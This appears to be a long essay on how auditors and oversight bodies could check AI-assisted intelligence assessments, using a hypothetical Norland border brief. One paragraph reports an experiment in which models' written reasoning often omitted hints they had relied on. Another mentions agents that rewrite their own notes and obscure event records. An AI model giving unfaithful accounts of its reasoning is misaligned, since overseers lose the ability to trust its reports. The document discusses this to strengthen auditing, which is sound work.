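The auditor can work backwards from the sentence the minister read. He uses the map to find the customs official's report, which describes the order as an unsigned draft. That caveat is missing from the raw output, so the analyst did not delete it. The auditor then reads the passage the model received. If it stopped before the words "It was a draft", the program that split the report caused the error, and a better model would not have helped. If the passage included those words, the model left them out. An auditor who had only the brief and its endnotes could not tell these faults apart.

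The analyst's edit had a more direct effect on the minister's decision. She changed the tool's "likely" to "highly likely", and only the stronger wording justified spending £8 million on another route. She may have done this because a second report also mentioned the order. If the map traces both reports to the same official, the auditor has found circular reporting. But the analyst might not have raised the estimate if the summary had mentioned that the order was a draft. The auditor can therefore use the record to separate the causes, but not to settle how much blame she deserves.

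Keeping the rejected passages takes little storage. Saving 100 passages of 200 words for each brief would take about 120 kilobytes, or about 1.2 gigabytes a year for ten thousand briefs. Preserving the collection takes more work, because reports arrive, change and disappear. An agency can avoid copying all 40,000 reports each time by keeping every version of each report and recording when that version entered or left the collection.

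After a failure, someone might want to alter the record. The agency can guard against this by giving each entry a hash, a short code calculated from the entry's contents and the previous entry's code. If someone changes "did not open the report" to "opened the report", the code no longer matches, and neither do the codes of later entries. A person who controlled the whole log could recalculate every code, so the agency would need to regularly give a copy of the latest one to someone outside the team. Even an unaltered log can show only that a report was open for four minutes, not that anyone read it.

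### Repeating the answer

An auditor who asks the same question again may not be able to reproduce the error, because a language model usually picks each word partly at random from several likely candidates. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a workshop of more than 400 people, held by the US standards institute, NIST, identified this variation as an obstacle to investigating incidents that involve AI.

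Suppose the model drops the official's caveat in 5% of its answers. An auditor who repeats the question 20 times has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of never seeing the error, so failing to reproduce it would not show that it never happened. Repeating the question is still useful if the agency kept the original output. If the caveat is missing from 18 of 20 answers, the tool has a systematic fault, and other briefs probably contain similar errors. If it is missing from only one, the auditor may learn more by asking why the reviewer didn't catch the omission.

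The auditor can repeat the question only while the agency still has the model. Commercial suppliers retire old versions, and an inquiry may begin years after an assessment. An agency could negotiate the right to keep a retired version, or use a model whose files it holds itself. If it can do neither, it could keep detailed records of the models, data sources and outside services it used, as the NIST report recommends. These would at least show what has changed.

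Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This could help an auditor, but it may leave out what influenced the answer. In a 2025 experiment, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's R1. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should still test the stated reasoning against the model's behaviour, for example by asking a neutral version of the Norland question and checking whether the model still answers "likely".

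Auditing is harder when a system searches repeatedly, because one answer may depend on 150 searches and several sets of notes. According to TechTarget's *News brief*, joint guidance from American, British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand agencies lists "obscured event records" among the concerns about AI agents. If an agent rewrites its notes as it works and the log keeps only the final version, an auditor cannot see when a false claim first appeared.

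### Sensitive logs and unlogged tools

A complete log would be very valuable to a spy. A spy who read the question "Is our customs source in Norland still reliable?" would learn that the agency has a source in Norland's customs service and that someone doubts him.

Agencies do not always keep track of such material. IPCO oversees British authorities' use of covert powers. Its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025) describes a review of laptops, tablets and USB sticks at MI5 and at GCHQ, which intercepts communications. Both agencies were unable to locate a considerable number of devices that might have held secret material, some of it potentially top secret. Most of these devices were encrypted or needed a PIN. IPCO blamed poor systems for tracking when devices were issued and returned.

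An agency could reduce the risk by deleting old questions, but it might then delete one needed to explain a failure. A better option is to store the log separately, restrict access to the names of sources and record every time someone reads the log. The agency must also decide whether managers can read the log routinely. An analyst who expects her manager to see every question may stop asking basic ones, or stop asking for the case against her own view.

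An analyst may also use a tool that the agency does not log, such as a chatbot on her own phone, so an empty log does not prove that she wrote the brief without AI. Software could flag 300 words that appear in a draft all at once, but she might have pasted them from her own notes. Giving analysts a good approved tool would probably reduce the problem more than trying to detect every unapproved one.

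### What 300 clean claims can prove

An agency also needs to know about errors that have not yet caused a visible failure. To find them, an auditor can draw claims at random from a year's briefs and compare each with its source. Suppose the auditor checks 300 claims and finds no errors.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or about 0.99%. The auditor can therefore report, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1%. A shortcut called the rule of three gives 3 ÷ 300, or 1%.

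If the year's briefs contained 50,000 claims, an error rate of 1% would mean 500 errors. To lower the upper limit on the error rate from 1% to 0.1%, an auditor would need to check about 3,000 claims instead of 300 and find no errors. At three minutes a claim, that would take 150 hours instead of 15.

The calculation assumes that the auditor notices every error in his sample. If he notices only 80% of them, the upper limit rises to about 1.25%. It also assumes the claims are independent. Suppose he took ten claims from each of 30 briefs, and the tool tended to get all ten right or all ten wrong. He would in effect have checked only 30 independent claims, and the upper limit would be about 10%. Taking one claim from each of 300 briefs would avoid most of this problem.

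A random sample may also contain few of the most important claims. If key judgements make up 5% of all claims, a sample of 300 will include about 15. Finding no errors in those 15 gives an upper limit of about 18% for their error rate, which is too high to reassure a minister who reads mainly key judgements. The auditor should therefore sample key judgements separately. Checking the claims in a text doesn't show what was left out, so omissions need a separate test.

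### Recording what the machine did, and why the analyst agreed

A cautious agency could treat AI as a new source of error and require analysts to mark what it contributed to a text and describe the prompts they used. If an assessment proved wrong, reviewers could use these notes and the audit log to check whether a judgement derived from AI had led to the mistake.

The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* goes further, suggesting that AI could make analysis easier to audit than when people did all the work. The practitioners who wrote it are building such a system, so they have an interest in its success. They argue that a finished paper leaves out most of the reasoning behind it, including the explanations an analyst rejected and her doubts about a source. If AI sorted and tagged the material, she would have time to record each judgement, when she made it, as structured data that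 nobody could revise later. An entry might state how reliable the customs official is and how much weight his report deserves.

The agency could then compare her forecasts with what happened. The practitioners suggest using Brier scores. The score for one forecast is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Since the crossing stayed open, a forecast of 85% would score 0.85², or about 0.72, while a forecast of 65% would score about 0.42. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25.

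A single bad score proves little, because events with an 85% chance fail to happen 15% of the time. But if only 60 of 100 events that an analyst rated at 85% happened, she is probably overconfident. Her recorded weights might then show a pattern, such as too much trust in officials who have seen documents but do not know what their ministers intend.

In 2014 Mandel and Barnes published a study of 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports, and found them generally well calibrated. They did this without generative AI, so the practitioners are wrong to claim that their approach makes analytic accuracy measurable "for the first time in history". AI might make it practical to score forecasts routinely, which would still be worthwhile.

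The practitioners are more careful about other claims. They acknowledge that their approach does not automatically make analysts more accurate, and that they have not yet demonstrated it over a long period. They also accept that a model's explanation of its reasoning is not a faithful record of why it reached a conclusion, so their system uses AI to handle large volumes of material and records the judgements of human analysts.

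An auditor of the Norland brief would benefit from both approaches. Marking the AI's contribution would show that the analyst changed the tool's "likely" to "highly likely". A structured record would show how far she trusted the official, which could explain the change. But recording reasons takes effort, and an analyst who must assign a weight to each of 200 reports may start entering 0.7 for all of them.

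The practitioners also want customers to be able to question the latest judgements whenever they like. An agency that allowed this would have to save every answer exactly as the customer received it. Two ministers who asked an hour apart could receive different assessments, and without these records neither could later prove what the agency had told them.

### Who can open the record

Outside overseers often have the right to see secret papers, but most spend more time checking whether agencies obeyed the law than whether their assessments were sound. The table compares the main oversight bodies in four countries.

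| Body | Access | Main limit | Published review of AI in intelligence, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US inspectors general | Direct access to their agency's records | An agency head can stop an inquiry on national security grounds but must tell Congress | None found |
| US congressional intelligence committees | Can request intelligence material and issue subpoenas | Agencies may resist in order to protect sources | None found |
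| UK Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Can compel authorities to hand over documents | Covers covert powers, not assessments in general | Framework only; no detailed findings |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee | Can request information from the agencies and the Joint Intelligence Organisation | Ministers can withhold some sensitive material | None found |
| Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency | All information except Cabinet confidences | Makes recommendations, not orders | In progress in December 2025; no findings found |
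| Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security | Can compel documents and testimony | Makes recommendations, not orders | None found |

An American inspector general works inside an agency but reports to both the agency's head and Congress. The CIA's inspector general could examine the Norland log without waiting for a complaint. But inspectors general can lose their jobs. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires.

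Congressional committees have sometimes tested the analysis itself. Staff working on the Senate committee's 2004 report on Iraq compared the main judgements about weapons with the intelligence behind them, and found that most were overstated or unsupported. A similar inquiry into an AI-assisted assessment would also need the prompts, the retrieved passages and the raw output. Committees still carry out large retrospective reviews, such as the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), which examines how far 25 years of reform have corrected the failures before the attacks of 11 September 2001. That review is not about AI-assisted assessments.

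Australia's inspector-general has examined whether agencies' assessments were independent, which is closer to the Norland problem than most oversight work. New Zealand's office of the same name began its work on AI with *Global AI frameworks and regulation*, a survey of the rules on AI and what is publicly known about its use by intelligence agencies. It planned a second report on how New Zealand's own security service uses AI.

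The Canadian review could go further than a survey. NSIRA's *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) covers how departments define, use and govern AI. It opened on 27 October 2025 with a letter from the agency's chair, Marie Deschamps, to ministers and to organisations ranging from the spy service to the food inspection agency. Reviewers can ask for documents, interviews and access to systems, and may inspect some systems independently. An inspector with that access could run the Norland question instead of relying on a manager's description of the tool.

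NSIRA listed the review as in progress in December 2025, and no findings appear to be public yet. Its stated aim is to set a baseline for later reviews, so it may describe the tools without measuring how often they are wrong. The tools may also change before NSIRA reports. CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026) reported in January that the spy service was about to test AI for transcribing audio and translating documents.

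### The British commissioner's powers

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Brian Leveson, has shown that he can obtain papers a minister wants to withhold. During an inspection of the Foreign Office in November 2023, his staff learned of documents cited in applications to authorise certain overseas activities. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to release them, and his department offered a summary of his conclusions instead. No public authority had previously refused the commissioner a document. Leveson made a formal request under his power to compel disclosure, and a new Foreign Secretary released the papers that September. An auditor of an AI-assisted brief should also insist on the original log, since a summary could leave out the passage that explains an error.

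In the spring, IPCO (2025) published two documents on its approach to AI. Its remit covers AI tools, whether specially built or part of ordinary office software, that authorities use to apply for covert powers, carry out authorised activity, or analyse and manage the resulting data. A tool that summarised the intercepted call about barriers would therefore probably fall within the remit, but one that summarised only Norland's newspapers would not.

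The inspectors check whether a use of AI is lawful, necessary and proportionate. A tool could meet all three tests and still leave out the official's caveat. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee is better placed to investigate that failure, because it can ask how the Joint Intelligence Organisation reached its judgement.

IPCO has limited resources for its growing work on AI. It oversees about 600 public authorities and carried out 393 inspections in 2024, but its allocation for 2025/26 fell by about 4%, to £15.31 million. In IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2024 Annual Report*, Leveson called constrained resources a persistent concern and said that overseeing AI requires more technical expertise.

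A panel of six experts advises the Investigatory Powers Commissioner on technology, according to Computer Weekly. Panel members joined inspections at MI5, MI6 and GCHQ in 2024, so the commissioner has some independent technical help. Much of the panel's advice is too sensitive to publish, according to IPCO's *Technology Advisory Panel*. IPCO promised to include an update on AI in its annual report for 2025, but the list in IPCO's *Annual Reports* did not include that report as of August 2026.

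### Privacy International's criticism

On 3 November 2026 the British campaign group Privacy International published *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, a report on how the UK intelligence agencies use AI and what rules apply to them. The group believes the agencies probably use AI to summarise, translate, find important items in large collections and profile people. It found that the agencies can be exempt from safeguards in data protection, human rights and equality law, and that the Investigatory Powers Act, the 2016 law on surveillance powers, leaves serious gaps. It wants stronger safeguards and a ban on some uses of AI, especially in automated decisions.

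Privacy International's companion article, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, makes the broader claim that British agencies are using AI "with few guardrails or consequences". That claim is harder to verify than the finding on exemptions, which anyone can check by reading the laws. The group acknowledges that it had to rely on leaks, procurement notices, public statements and comparisons with other countries for its account of what the agencies do. The claim about guardrails also understates the commissioner's power to compel disclosure, though he has not published enough about his AI inspections to show how well that power works in practice.

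The exemptions matter most to people the agencies watch or profile. Removing the exemptions might help someone an AI tool had wrongly linked to a crime, but it would do much less to expose a faulty assessment of Norland's border.

The government does not appear to have replied directly to the report. A week after its publication, the security minister defended the Act at the commissioner's own conference, praising "a world-leading system of independent oversight" and saying that the commissioner was "no rubber stamp" (Jarvis, 2026, *Security Minister speech at the IPCO Conference*). The dispute over the Foreign Office papers supports his claim about the commissioner, but it does not resolve the complaint that the Act is poorly suited to AI. The government had already received advice that changes in technology, including AI, would probably require replacing the Act completely in the 2030s.
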